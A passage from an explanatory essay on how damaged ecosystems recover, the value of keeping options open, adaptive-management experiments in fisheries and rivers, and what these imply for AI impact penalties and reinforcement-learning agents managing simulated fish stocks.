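Holly Jones later led a larger review, *Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems* (Jones, Jones and colleagues, 2018), with a less hopeful result. It compared 5,142 variables from 400 studies with their values before the disturbance or at undisturbed sites nearby. The median variable started at 10 percent of its reference value, and the median recovery rate was 2.9 percent a year. Most of these ecosystems would recover within decades if that rate held, but recovery slowed with time, and ecosystems that had been recovering for longer were no closer to complete recovery than the others.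 Lakes and rivers were furthest from complete recovery.

Active restoration, such as replanting, was not consistently faster or more complete than ending the disturbance. This is weak evidence against restoration, because only 16 of the 400 studies included both approaches. Managers may also intervene mainly where recovery is slow, which would hide a benefit. A review of 66 studies of rebuilt streams found that physical restoration does not ensure that ecosystem functioning recovers (*Hydromorphological Restoration of Streams Does Not Ensure the Recovery of Ecosystem Functioning*).

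Even an ecosystem that recovers completely has fewer organisms and less diversity in the meantime. Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues (2017) measured this shortfall in *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt*, using data from 3,035 plots. Recovering ecosystems had 46 to 51 percent fewer organisms than reference sites, over an average of 22 years, and 27 to 33 percent less diversity, over an average of 16. Missing half the organisms for 22 years adds up to the same shortfall as missing all of them for 11. This cumulative shortfall corresponds to the forgone catch in the harvesting model.

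The speed of recovery also depends on what people measure. *Biodiversity resilience in a tropical rainforest* (Metz, Farwig and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 16 groups of organisms, from bacteria to trees, on 62 plots in an Ecuadorian lowland rainforest. The plots included old forest, active farms and farmland abandoned up to 38 years earlier. Within 30 years of abandonment, the number of organisms and their diversity were typically more than 90 percent of the way back to old-forest levels, while the mix of species was about 75 percent similar to that of old forest.

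On former pasture, the median group of organisms needed about 21 years to regain 90 percent of its old diversity but 77 years to regain 90 percent of its old species mix. For small invertebrates in the leaf litter, the estimate for species mix was 258 years. An AI that counted species would report a recovered forest decades before the old mix of species had returned. Nearby forest also helped recovery, since it still covered about three-quarters of the landscape and could supply seeds and animals, so a cleared plot far from any forest would probably recover more slowly.

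### Phosphorus in a lake bed

Lake Fure, near Copenhagen, shows how phosphorus stored in sediment can delay a lake's recovery. Sewage carried phosphorus into the lake for decades, and much of it settled on the lake bed. According to *Decade-long time delays in nutrient and plant species dynamics*, the input grew 25-fold over 40 years before the concentration in the water rose abruptly in the 1960s.

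Sewage treatment reduced the phosphorus input from about 1970, but the concentration in the water did not begin to fall for five years. In 2014 it was still markedly higher than in 1931, because the sediment was releasing the phosphorus it had stored.

Most lakes recover faster than this. *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* cites a review of 35 cases in which most lakes settled into a new state 10 to 15 years after the inputs fell. By contrast, Boyle, Moyle and colleagues (2023) report that the sediment of Lake Søbygaard, also in Denmark, has released exceptional amounts of phosphorus for several decades, although the outside supply fell by 80 to 90 percent in 1982.

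Managers can speed a lake's recovery by dredging the sediment or by adding iron or alum, which help the sediment hold phosphorus (Sondergaard, Jensen and Jeppesen, 2001, *Retention and Internal Loading of Phosphorus in Shallow, Eutrophic Lakes*). The benefits last only if the amount of phosphorus entering the lake from outside has fallen far enough. An AI planning such a restoration would need to model the sediment as well as the water, because if it modeled only the water, it would predict that the lake would clear soon after the sewage stopped.

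### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Undoing damage can have side effects of its own. Australia's Macquarie Island, about halfway between Tasmania and Antarctica, had no land mammals until people arrived in the nineteenth century. They brought cats, which killed tens of thousands of seabirds a year, and rabbits, which stripped the vegetation.

In 1978 managers introduced the myxoma virus, which causes a deadly disease in rabbits, and their number fell from about 130,000 to under 20,000 in the 1980s. The managers then set out to remove the cats and killed the last one in 2000. By 2006 the island again had about 130,000 rabbits.

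In 2009 Dana Bergstrom and colleagues attributed the increase in rabbits largely to the loss of the cats, which had eaten rabbits as well as birds. They estimated that the vegetation had changed on nearly 40 percent of the island between 2000 and 2007. John Dowding and colleagues replied that the case against cat removal was weak and that the virus's declining effectiveness mattered more. The earlier rabbit numbers partly support their view, since the island had about 130,000 rabbits before the virus, despite having plenty of cats. But cats that couldn't control 130,000 rabbits might still have held back the much smaller population left after the virus. Nobody can separate the two causes with confidence, because the cats disappeared while the virus was weakening.

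The governments of Australia and Tasmania then paid about 25 million Australian dollars to remove the rabbits, rats and mice together. Crews dropped poison bait from helicopters, spread a second rabbit virus, and hunted the surviving rabbits with dogs. The bait also killed more than 2,000 native birds. In 2014 the managers declared the island free of all three pests, and vegetation has since grown back across much of the island.

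Removing the cats was therefore part of a successful restoration, but the island's condition worsened for several years before it improved. An AI required to restore the island without ever making its vegetation worse could have rejected the removal. If the AI had been rewarded only for removing cats, it would have earned its full reward in 2000, despite the damage that followed.

### The value of keeping options open

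Recovery is often slow and incomplete, so it can be worth delaying a change until people know more about what they would lose. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting can be worthwhile even for a decision maker who is indifferent to risk.

Suppose a government can drain a wetland for farming, which pays 8 in each of two periods. If it preserves the wetland, it earns nothing in the first period, and in the second the wetland turns out to be worth either 0 or 30, with equal odds. The government can still drain the wetland in the second period, but draining is irreversible.

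Draining now yields 8 + 8 = 16. If the government waits but learns nothing, in the second period it must choose between 8 from farming and an average of 15 from the wetland. It keeps the wetland, so waiting yields 15, and draining now is better.

If the government will learn the wetland's value before the second period, it can keep the wetland when it is worth 30 and drain it when it is worth 0. Waiting then yields

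½ × 30 + ½ × 8 = 19

which beats 16. The information adds 4 to the value of waiting and nothing to the value of draining now, because the government could no longer act on it. Economists call this gain quasi-option value. An analyst who replaced the uncertain wetland with its average value of 15 would drain it and lose 3.

If the government can instead restore the whole wetland in the second period at a cost of 10, it should drain now, farm for one period, and restore only if the wetland proves valuable. That yields 8 + ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × 8 = 22, compared with 19 from waiting. If restoration costs 20, the same plan yields 17, so waiting is better, even though restoring a valuable wetland would still be worth the money. Waiting is also better if restoration costs 10 but brings back only 70 percent of the wetland's value, because the plan then yields 17.5. Restoration is possible in all three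 cases, but draining first makes sense only when restoration is both cheap and complete.

Waiting doesn't always keep options open. Norway, for example, loses options if it waits while pink salmon spread through its rivers. Waiting also has a benefit only if the government can get the information without draining and will act on it.

Krakovna and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI with a future-task reward, which the agent gets for keeping later tasks possible. But their reward gives every goal state the same probability, while the wetland calculation depends on how much each outcome is worth and on what people will learn. Krakovna and colleagues also show that a reward for being able to return to the starting state is a special case of the future-task reward, with only one future task. Like the unreachability penalty, this return reward gives the agent no reason to avoid further damage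 once it has done something irreversible.

### Learning which actions can't be undone

Computing reachability requires a model of the world. Grinsztajn and colleagues instead train a neural network on the order of events. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) explains the idea with a glass and a rubber ball. A dropped glass is always whole first and broken afterwards, while a ball falls and bounces back. The network receives two observations in random order and predicts which came first. If it predicts the order with near certainty, the change between them is probably irreversible.

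Two kinds of agent use this estimate. One loses reward for actions that look irreversible. The other has a filter that rejects those actions and makes the agent choose again.

In a simulated field where walking on the grass left permanent brown tracks, the agent with the penalty kept to the path, although its task reward didn't depend on the grass. In a task where an agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, even an agent that chose its actions at random kept the pole up for the full 50,000 steps once it had the filter, while standard learning agents typically lasted fewer than 3,000.

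A ban on irreversible actions is sometimes too strict. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, only about 1 percent of moves are irreversible, but roughly half the levels can't be solved without one. An agent that was penalized for irreversible moves, but not barred from making them, solved almost all levels.

In an ecosystem, the order of events can mislead such a network. If a fishing fleet has only ever grown, the records will show a large stock first and a small one later, and the decline will look irreversible even if nobody has tried to fish less. Grinsztajn and colleagues recognize this problem and assume that the agent varies its behavior. If it takes every available action with a probability of at least ρ, and an action can be undone in K steps, their score for that action is at least

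ρᴷ/2

A manager who chose among ten quotas at random would have a ρ of 0.1. If recovery takes eight yearly steps, the guaranteed minimum is 0.000000005, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Mistaking a permanent decline for a reversible one is more dangerous. A stock that has stayed above its threshold rises and falls with the weather, so a network trained on its records would learn that declines are reversible. Nothing in those records shows that a slightly larger decline would be permanent.

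*Learning to Undo* (2025) describes a more direct method, which counts actual returns. After each action, the program stores the state the agent was in and sets a deadline of K steps for returning to it. It records a 1 if the agent gets back in time and a 0 if not, and keeps a running average for each action. A simulator can produce these results quickly, but in a real fishery with a ten-year deadline, recording a single 0 would take ten years. The designer also has to decide what counts as a return, because a fish stock never goes back to exactly the same number, ages and sizes of fish.

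### Repairing harm on computers

Mistakes are much easier to undo on a computer than in an ecosystem. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) studies AI agents that operate a desktop computer and have already done damage, such as posting employees' private data in a public channel. The agent must then return to a safe state, which need not be the original one. If it has installed a malicious update, for example, it can stop the harmful program, restore the system from a trusted backup, or wipe the disk and start again.

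To learn which repairs people prefer, the researchers collected 1,130 comparisons of written recovery plans and trained a small model to predict the choices. The agent then wrote ten plans for each problem and carried out the one the small model scored highest. On 50 test tasks, human judges preferred its repairs about 67 percent of the time over those of the same agent without this help, a gain of 120 points on a chess-style rating scale. When a general-purpose model chose the plan using a written list of criteria, the gain was 75 points.

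People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted repairs, even when these were less thorough. This preference is reasonable for a misplaced file but riskier in an ecosystem, where removing one species can let another multiply. The judges agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Li and colleagues interpret this as genuine disagreement about what makes a good repair, and people who fish, farm or protect birds would probably disagree at least as much.

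The study assumes that something else has already detected the harm. For northern cod, detecting the harm was most of the problem. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that even on a computer, some damage can't be undone.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a computer exactly to an earlier state: a full record of that state must exist, the person or program responsible must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. In their tests, restoring a saved copy of a whole file brought back the old text but erased the edits that someone else had made since. Merging the old and new versions kept those edits when the two sets of changes were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped.

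Few AI agents can undo their actions even where backups are possible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back mistakes in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer covered a way to undo effects outside the agent, such as a payment.

### Why extinction has no backup

The restoration of Macquarie Island could not bring back its native parakeet, which died out in the 1890s after people introduced predators. Extinction meets none of Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions. Frozen tissue or a published genome preserves only part of a species. A living population also has many different individuals, the microbes they carry and, in many animals, behavior that the young learn from adults.

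Nobody can simply restore an extinct species, even with a good record of it. The last Pyrenean ibex, a kind of wild goat, died in 2000. Scientists had frozen some of her skin cells, and in 2003 a surrogate mother, a cross between a Spanish ibex and a domestic goat, gave birth to a clone. The kid died within minutes because its lungs were malformed. Even a healthy clone would have had no mate, because all the cells came from one female.

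The rest of the ecosystem also continues to change after a species is lost. Competitors take over its food and nesting sites, and its predators decline or switch to other prey. Reintroducing the species decades later would be a new intervention with its own side effects, and could displace the competitors that replaced it.

The nearest thing to a backup for a wild population is a living population somewhere else. The California condor could be returned to the wild because conservationists acted before it went extinct. By 1987 they had caught every remaining wild condor, 27 birds in all, and today's wild condors descend from them.

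In the harvesting model, the collapse removes 4.56 units of biomass and extinction would remove the last 0.44. A penalty on lost biomass is therefore about ten times as large for the collapse as for extinction, although managers could undo the collapse in eight years by closing the fishery. An undiscounted reachability penalty applies to extinction but not to the collapse, because the collapse is reversible. A designer who wants an AI to avoid both needs to measure what the AI destroys and whether anyone can restore it.

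## Can managers learn by experiment without causing the harm they fear?

Managers often can't tell from the records whether they are close to causing a collapse or whether they could undo one. In the simulations by Boettiger and colleagues, for example, the records of a healthy stock gave no sign of the threshold below it. To find out, somebody has to change how people use the ecosystem and see what happens.

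Adaptive management means managing a resource so that decisions also serve as experiments on how it works. Holling and colleagues described the approach in a 1978 book, *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, and Carl Walters developed much of the theory in a 1986 book. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis summarized Walters's book in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986), which describes three parts of the work. Analysts build several models that all fit past experience but predict different results under untried conditions. They then look for the best policy, counting both what each decision yields now and what later managers will learn from it. The agency also improves its monitoring and helps the fishing industry become flexible enough to cope with surprises.

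Adaptive management can be passive or active. A passive manager picks the model that fits best and acts as if it were true until the evidence contradicts it. An active manager sometimes departs from the best policy under that model to test whether the model is wrong. Passive management often works well, but Walters warned that it can leave a stock stuck at an unproductive size from which the manager learns nothing.

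### Two stocks that look the same

Suppose a fish stock has stayed at 300,000 tonnes for years while a fleet lands 84,000 tonnes a year. In Schaefer's logistic model, the stock could have an intrinsic growth rate (r) of 0.4 per year and a carrying capacity (K) of 1,000,000 tonnes, because it would then grow by 0.4 × 300,000 × 0.7 = 84,000 tonnes a year. It could also have r = 0.56 and K = 600,000 tonnes, because 0.56 × 300,000 × 0.5 is also 84,000.

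If the large-stock hypothesis is right, the fleet has fished the stock down too far, and letting it grow to 500,000 tonnes would allow a yield of 100,000 tonnes a year. If the small-stock hypothesis is right, the stock is already at its most productive size. While the stock stays at 300,000 tonnes, the manager can't learn which hypothesis is right, even from a perfect survey. A passive manager who believes the small-stock hypothesis will keep landing 84,000 tonnes a year and never see a reason to change.

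Walters found this problem in the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia. The data covered only the numbers of spawning fish that managers had allowed in the past. Two curves fitted those data, and one predicted larger catches if managers let more fish spawn.

The manager has to change the size of the stock to learn which model is right. The table compares a small cut in the catch with a large one, based on an original calculation from the logistic model with yearly steps.

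| Years after the cut | Large stock, catch cut by 5 percent | Small stock, catch cut by 5 percent | Large stock, catch halved | Small stock, catch halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 304,000 | 304,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| 3 | 315,000 | 313,000 | 443,000 | 418,000 |
| 5 | 329,000 | 321,000 | 558,000 | 469,000 |

Five years after the small cut, the two possible stocks differ by about 2.5 percent, which a survey with a 10 percent error can't detect. After the large cut they differ by 19 percent.

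Bayes' rule gives the amount a manager should learn from a survey:

P(large | survey) = P(large) · L(large) / [P(large) · L(large) + P(small) · L(small)]

Here P is the probability the manager gave each stock beforehand, and L is how likely the survey result would be if that stock were the real one. Suppose the manager starts with even odds, halves the catch, and gets a survey estimate of 540,000 tonnes after five years. If the survey has a 10 percent error with a bell-shaped distribution, the probability of the large stock rises only from 50 to 72 percent. With a 5 percent error, it rises to 99 percent. An experiment that changes the catch enough can therefore still fail if the monitoring is too imprecise.

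The test also reduces the fleet's catch by 42,000 tonnes a year. If the stock is small, the fleet can catch the fish that have built up, and it loses about 68,000 tonnes in total over six years. If the stock is large, the fleet is 137,000 tonnes behind after six years but then lands an extra 16,000 tonnes a year, so it catches up about nine years later. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, the test is worth running if the chance of a large stock is above 44 percent, assuming the test gives a clear answer. With a factor of 0.90, this test is not worth running even if the stock is certain to be large.

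### What an impact penalty does to the test

Suppose an AI manages this stock under a penalty on all change, and doing nothing means leaving the catch at 84,000 tonnes. Halving the catch could change the stock by 258,000 tonnes in five years, while the 5 percent cut would change it by 29,000 at most. The penalty would therefore be largest for halving the catch, which is the test that would settle the question.

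Relaxing the penalty just enough to allow small changes may be worse than not experimenting. In the cases Walters and others had analyzed by 1986, the largest long-term harvests came from making either no deliberate changes or large, informative ones. Small policy changes, which Walters called "tinkering", disrupted the industry and taught managers almost nothing.

A penalty on lost biomass alone would allow this test, because managers would learn by fishing less. Answering other questions requires more pressure. Ana Parma and Richard Deriso studied how managers could learn whether fishing or the environment causes Pacific halibut stocks to rise and fall. The critical test would be to keep fishing hard while the stock declined. In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, Walters (1997) considers this very costly and risky. And in the harvesting model with two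 stable states, a manager who looks for the threshold by raising the pressure has to cross it to find it.

Neither kind of penalty credits the agent for what managers could learn from a change, because the deviation measures compare states of the world and leave out a manager's uncertainty about the stock. That uncertainty grows when policy holds steady, since the climate and the mix of species change and old data gradually stop applying. Walters drew the options as a doughnut. Policies in the hole hold steady and let uncertainty grow, policies in the ring make changes large enough to reduce it, and policies outside the ring are too dangerous to defend. A strict impact penalty keeps an agent in the hole by discouraging the larger changes that would reduce uncertainty.

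Managers can reduce this conflict if they have several similar stocks. Suppose a province has 30 similar walleye lakes with equal catches. If managers halve the catch in three of them, the province's total falls by only 5 percent, and they can use the other lakes to see how much of any change comes from the weather. The designer could then apply the penalty to the province as a whole and set a separate limit on how far any one lake may change.

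But a small test can mislead if the important process happens on a larger scale. In the 1970s, Walters and Ray Hilborn proposed letting many more Fraser River sockeye spawn. Government biologists wanted to try it at one or a few spawning sites. Walters and Hilborn objected that salmon might recolonize abandoned sites only if numbers rose across the whole river, so a local trial would miss the main benefit. Pink salmon made a similar recovery in the same river, where a few thousand reached one upstream tributary in the early 1950s and several million were returning to the upper river by the late 1980s.

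### Closing the North West Shelf to trawlers

*Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery* (Sainsbury, 1991) describes how scientists designed an experiment for a whole community of fish off tropical Western Australia. Taiwanese trawlers had worked the North West Shelf since 1972. Between 1962 and 1983 the total weight of fish stayed about the same, but the share of emperors and snappers fell from 40–60 percent to about 10 percent, while threadfin bream and lizardfish rose from about 10 to 25 percent. This mattered little to the Taiwanese fleet, which could sell all these fish at similar prices. But Australian fishermen used traps to catch emperors and snappers and had no profitable market for the bream.

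Sainsbury considered four explanations:

- Each group was responding only to fishing and to its own numbers.
- Emperors and snappers had held back the bream and lizardfish until trawlers removed them.
- Bream and lizardfish were holding back the emperors and snappers.
- The trawls had torn up the sponges and corals that emperors and snappers live among.

Cameras on research nets gave some support to the last of the four explanations. Emperors appeared in 2.1 percent of photographs that showed large seabed animals and in 0.3 percent of the others. But models of all four explanations were consistent with the historical data, so Sainsbury gave every version of the models the same probability.

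He then calculated the value of knowing which explanation was right. The best plan under any of the first three was the same moderate rate of trap fishing, so telling them apart had no value to managers. If the fourth was right, the best rate was three times as high. The table shows the expected value of each plan, allowing for the chance that a trap fishery would never grow in such a remote place.

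| Plan | Expected value (millions of Australian dollars) |
|---|---|
| Keep licensing foreign trawlers | 10.0 |
| Switch to trap fishing at once | 35.4 |
| Keep trawling and surveying for five years, then choose | 35.6 |
| Experiment on the whole shelf for five years, then choose | 37.4 |
| Experiment on half the shelf for five years, then choose | 40.6 |

In both experiments, all fishing in the test area stops for two years and trap fishing follows for three. Five years of surveys without an experiment add almost nothing, because they can't show whether the sponges and fish would come back. Experimenting on half the shelf does best because trawlers keep paying licence fees for the other half. Sainsbury found that experiments shorter than about five years often led managers to the wrong explanation, while those longer than about 15 often cost more than the extra knowledge was worth.

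The federal authorities were at first content to leave things as they were, but then joined the state in closing one area to foreign trawlers in 1985 and another in 1987. This created three areas with different treatments. Neither government formally adopted the experiment as policy, though Sainsbury reports that his analysis strongly influenced the closures. In 1988 Australian trawlers moved into the closed areas, which he had not anticipated in his plan.

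A 1997 analysis found that seabed life and the fish associated with it had both increased somewhat. Keesing, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 100 sites in 2017. In *Long-term recovery of trawled marine communities* (2021), they estimate that trawling had depleted seabed animals by 5 to 35 percent, depending on the type, and that by 2017 the region's populations had largely recovered to within a few percent of their earlier levels. Emperors and snappers had increased along with the seabed life in most of the places they examined.

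Some areas did not follow the expected pattern. Fish did not increase significantly in an area closed to trawling since 1998, but they did in the core of the modern trawl fishery. In another area, much of it in a marine park closed since 1993, both fish and seabed life appeared to decline for unknown reasons. Keesing and colleagues suggest that the area closed in 1998 never had much habitat for these fish, while the best trawling grounds did. When an experiment uses only a few large areas, differences between them are hard to separate from the effects of the treatment. The overall recovery supports the habitat explanation, but fishing also declined across the region, which would have helped the fish in any case.

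### Opening protected reefs to fishing

An experiment on the Great Barrier Reef required some deliberate harm. Surveys had found that coral trout and red throat emperor were more abundant, larger and older on reefs closed to fishing for over a decade than on open ones. But nobody had compared the reefs before the closures, so the closed reefs might already have been better places for fish.

*The Effects of Line Fishing on the Great Barrier Reef* (Mapstone, Davies and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment on 24 reefs in four regions. The researchers temporarily allowed line fishing on some of the closed reefs and tracked the fish through research catches and diver counts. Target fish numbers on those reefs dropped to about the level of the surrounding open reefs. This decline is much stronger evidence than the surveys alone that the closures had protected the fish. The effects on smaller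 fish that coral trout eat were unclear and varied by region.

An agent penalized for lost fish would have a reason to leave the closed reefs alone. But the experiment did limited harm, because it affected only a few of the reef system's nearly 4,000 separate populations of coral trout. Its results also helped evaluate closures across the whole system.

The experiment was slow to arrange. Researchers proposed it in 1988, and public consultation in 1995 and 1996 reached the federal parliament. According to Walters, environmental groups bitterly opposed it. They wanted more reefs closed and argued that computer models could estimate the effects of fishing.

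### Floods from Glen Canyon Dam

Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River just upstream of the Grand Canyon, traps the sand that once rebuilt the canyon's beaches, so the remaining sandbars erode. Since 1996 managers have occasionally released artificial floods, which lift sand from the riverbed and drop it along the banks.

Under a 2012 protocol, managers consider a flood in spring or autumn when storms have washed enough sand down the Paria River, a tributary below the dam. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam* lists floods in November of 2012, 2013, 2014, 2016 and 2018, and the first spring flood under the protocol in April 2023. Waiting for sand makes each flood more useful but weakens the experiment, because years with and without floods also differ in how much sand the river received.

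Researchers could see the effects of early floods on sand and beaches within days or weeks. The new sandbars then erode, so managers have to repeat the floods. Fish are harder to study because, as Walters notes, vertebrate populations seldom show their full response to a change in less than a decade or two.

The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dam, decided against a flood in autumn 2025. Its *LTEMP Experiments Update* (2026) still listed several possible kinds of flood in May 2026, including an autumn flood of up to 250 hours.

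By then the reservoir was shrinking, and the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) expected the dam to release record-warm water. Warm water helps smallmouth bass, an introduced predator, breed in the river below, where they threaten the humpback chub, a protected native fish. Managers could cool the river by releasing water from deep in the reservoir, but the deep outlets have no turbines (Fortune, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) puts the cost of replacing the lost electricity at an estimated $25 million for the year.

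The Associated Press (2026) reported in August that the bureau would not release the cool water that year because of concerns about hydropower. Withholding the water is also risky, because it leaves the chub more exposed to bass. Walters made the same point more generally, noting that people often reject experiments involving sensitive species as too risky without asking how safe the existing policy is.

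### Thirty years of duck hunting rules

Since 1995, the US Fish and Wildlife Service has used adaptive management to regulate duck hunting without deliberately disturbing the birds in order to learn. For mallards in the middle of the continent, scientists started with four models, which combined two views of whether hunting adds to natural deaths with two views of how strongly crowding reduces breeding.

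Each year, the models predict the next population, crews count the birds, and scientists use Bayes' rule to give more weight to the models that predicted well. The service then chooses the hunting rules that look best under the current weights. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the weights have changed significantly over the years.

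They class this learning as passive. The rules for mid-continent mallards have also changed little, staying at the most generous standard option since 1997. This limits what managers can learn about the effect of hunting, much as a steady catch hides the difference between the two stocks. The program has other advantages, because crews had already counted ducks every spring for decades before it began and the service has to make a new decision every year anyway.

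The models leave out climate change, which is now a problem. A model can be given a high weight because it predicted well for 20 years, then fail when the wetlands dry out.

### Why most plans never became experiments

These four programs are unusual. Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management and judged most of them failures because nobody ran an experiment. The few that included experiments had serious problems with monitoring. Ten years earlier, he had reviewed 25 planning exercises he took part in. Seven led to large experiments, and only two of those had a good statistical design.

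Martin Westgate and colleagues reached a similar result in 2013 after reviewing 1,336 articles on managing species and ecosystems. In 61 of the articles, researchers claimed to practise adaptive management, across 54 projects. Only 13 of those projects had published monitoring data and met the reviewers' criteria.

Walters blamed three institutional problems: a lack of resources for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a lack of people willing to lead. Monitoring is expensive because a good experiment has to measure several sites under each treatment, often for many years. If managers care about the whole ecosystem, they also have to monitor more than the target species.

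Managers who are reluctant to admit uncertainty often turn to more modelling. In seven of Walters's 25 cases, agencies responded to an initial model by collecting more background data and building more elaborate simulations. They seemed to assume that enough detail would reveal the right policy. But several detailed models can fit the same history and predict different futures, as in the example of the two stocks.

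Leadership matters because experiments provoke opposition. Walters describes scientists and officials who saw experiments as a threat to their own programs. Conservationists can also disagree. In the Florida Everglades, the snail kite, a bird of prey, has done well under existing water management, so restoring more natural flows could harm it.

People today bear the costs of an experiment, and later managers get most of the benefits. Walters notes that experiments seldom look worthwhile at the discount rates planners usually apply, 3 percent or more. He argues that industries should also count the risk of refusing to experiment. On the Hudson River, a trial that rescheduled power plants' refuelling shutdowns to spare young fish would have cost several million dollars a year. Environmental groups were demanding cooling towers that could cost $1 billion, and even a 10 percent chance of having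 to build them is an expected cost of $100 million.

The record may be better than it looks. Westgate's count misses agencies that learned something but never published it. Walters in effect counts only deliberate experiments as successes, which excludes passive programs such as the duck hunting rules. The North West Shelf closures also show that an analysis can improve decisions without becoming official policy.

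Planning can help even when no experiment follows. On the Kootenai River in the northwestern United States and Canada, Walters and Josh Korman modelled why white sturgeon stopped producing enough young after a dam was built. The timing fitted a reduction in summer flows. A loss of nutrients would have caused the failure years later, and a loss of backwaters would have caused it years earlier. The model therefore spared managers from spending money on two remedies unlikely to help the sturgeon.

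Chapman and colleagues add that managers often depart from the theory for good reasons, because the formal models leave out much of what managers face. These points make the planning look more useful, but they don't change the finding that managers rarely run the large experiments that Walters thought necessary.

### Which obstacles could AI remove?

AI is most likely to help with monitoring. In 1997 Walters recommended video, automatic sensors and paid local observers as cheaper ways to collect data. Cameras that count fish follow the same approach, and software can process far more readings than a person. In the two-stock example, halving the survey error made the same result much more informative.

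Reinforcement learning could also let managers consider more possibilities. On the Tallapoosa River in the southeastern United States, scientists spent nearly a decade adapting a dam's releases to the needs of fish, boaters and power customers. To make the calculation possible, they reduced the river to three states and the dam's options to four flow patterns. In Delaware Bay, planners compared only two models when deciding how to harvest horseshoe crabs, whose decline may harm migrating shorebirds. Chapman and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning could handle many more states and actions, because an agent can practise in a complex simulator without solving its equations exactly.

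Such an agent might learn to experiment. Suppose it trains on thousands of simulated fisheries, half with the large stock and half with the small one. If it can remember past surveys and its reward covers several decades, it could discover that cutting the catch early increases its total reward on average. This would be active adaptive management, although nobody had programmed the agent to do it. But the designer would have to include both stocks in the simulator, and a strong impact penalty during training would teach the agent not to experiment.

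Training on historical records can't replace the experiment. Chapman and colleagues point out that these records cover only the actions people took, so an agent can learn little about the alternatives from them. An algorithm learns no more than a person would from a record of 84,000-tonne catches from a steady stock. Many agents also stop learning once training ends. Such an agent would keep following its policy even if surveys showed that its simulator was wrong, which makes it less adaptive than a passive manager.

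AI does less to overcome the reluctance to admit uncertainty. Walters wanted officials to show the public rival explanations and say which test would distinguish between them. An agent that learns a policy without a model of the ecosystem may not provide such explanations. Chapman and colleagues warn that such an agent's decisions are harder to question, and that the expertise and computing power it needs could shift influence from public agencies to large technology companies.

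Someone still has to persuade a fleet to land half its usual catch, or power customers to pay $25 million for cooler water, and someone has to answer for the result. Chapman and colleagues ask whether anyone is at fault for a bad outcome when the decision came from an algorithm that learned by trial and error. An agency could address part of this before a test begins by publishing the question, the areas involved, the compensation and the result that would end the test. The researchers at Peter Lake, for example, chose in advance the warning levels at which they would stop adding fertilizer.

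## How do learning systems behave when they manage a living resource?

Researchers have put AI agents in charge of simulated fish stocks, which can be restarted after a collapse. The first agents used reinforcement learning. Later tests use language models, which read a description of the resource and state how much to take from it.

### Quotas and a tipping point

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues began with a problem mathematicians had already solved. A single fish stock grows with random variation, the agent sees its size each year, and the reward is the discounted catch. The best policy is constant escapement, which means leaving a fixed amount of fish in the water and catching everything above it.

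The agent never saw the growth equation, yet its total reward over 100 simulations was indistinguishable from that of the best policy. It left slightly more fish in the water than it should have, through error rather than caution. Its quotas were furthest off when the stock was very large, which rarely happened in the simulations, so mistakes there barely reduced its reward. An agent trained this way is least reliable in conditions it has rarely encountered, and an agent that manages well will rarely encounter a nearly collapsed stock.

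The second problem has a threshold. An ecosystem's surroundings steadily worsen, as they would in a warming sea, and the agent can spend money to slow or reverse the change. A number describing the surroundings starts at 0.19 and rises as they worsen. At about 0.215 the ecosystem drops to a low state, and it recovers only if the number falls to 0.165, a change twice as large as the rise that caused the drop. The agent earns a reward in proportion to the state of the ecosystem and pays a cost that rises with the square of its effort, so making an improvement in one year costs ten times as much as spreading it over ten.

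The rival policy was a simple rule that exactly cancelled each year's deterioration. The rule kept environmental conditions at their starting level, close to the threshold, and random shocks eventually pushed most of the simulated ecosystems across it. The agent instead spent heavily early on to move the ecosystem further from the threshold. It earned much less than the rule at first but overtook it by about the 200th time step. When an ecosystem tipped anyway, the agent usually paid for a rescue, but in 3 of the 100 simulations the ecosystem declined so far that the agent stopped spending on it.

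This agent did well partly because its reward included the state of the ecosystem, whereas a fishery's reward usually includes only the catch. A penalty on all change from an inaction baseline would have hindered the agent, as in the earlier example of the overflowing dam.

### A predator that nobody fishes

In *Pretty Darn Good Control* (2023), Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues compared a learned policy with two standard ones, constant escapement and a fixed harvest rate. They tuned both standard policies by trying many settings in the same simulators.

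| Simulated fishery | Result |
|---|---|
| One species with a threshold | The agent learns constant escapement, and the fixed rate does much worse |
| Three species, one of them fished | All three policies do about equally well |
| Three species, two of them fished | The agent does best, then the fixed rate, then constant escapement |
| The same, while one fished species' growth rate halves over 100 years | The agent keeps its lead |

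In the three-species fisheries, a predator eats two species that compete with each other. The fleet catches one or both of the prey but never the predator. Each simulation lasts 200 years but stops early if any of the three populations falls to 0.05, which is 90 to 95 percent below its natural level. The agent then receives a penalty of 100/t, where t is the year this happens.

Under every policy, most of the runs that stopped early did so because the predator nearly died out, the same kind of side effect as the hungry sea lions in the hake fishery. The standard policies base each species' catch only on that species' numbers, so they can't respond when the predator declines. The learned policy resembled constant escapement, except that the amount of fish it left depended on the other species. In one plotted run, it cut the catch of both prey as the predator became scarce, and the predator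 recovered. A lower fixed fishing rate could also protect the predator, but it gave up a considerable part of the catch.

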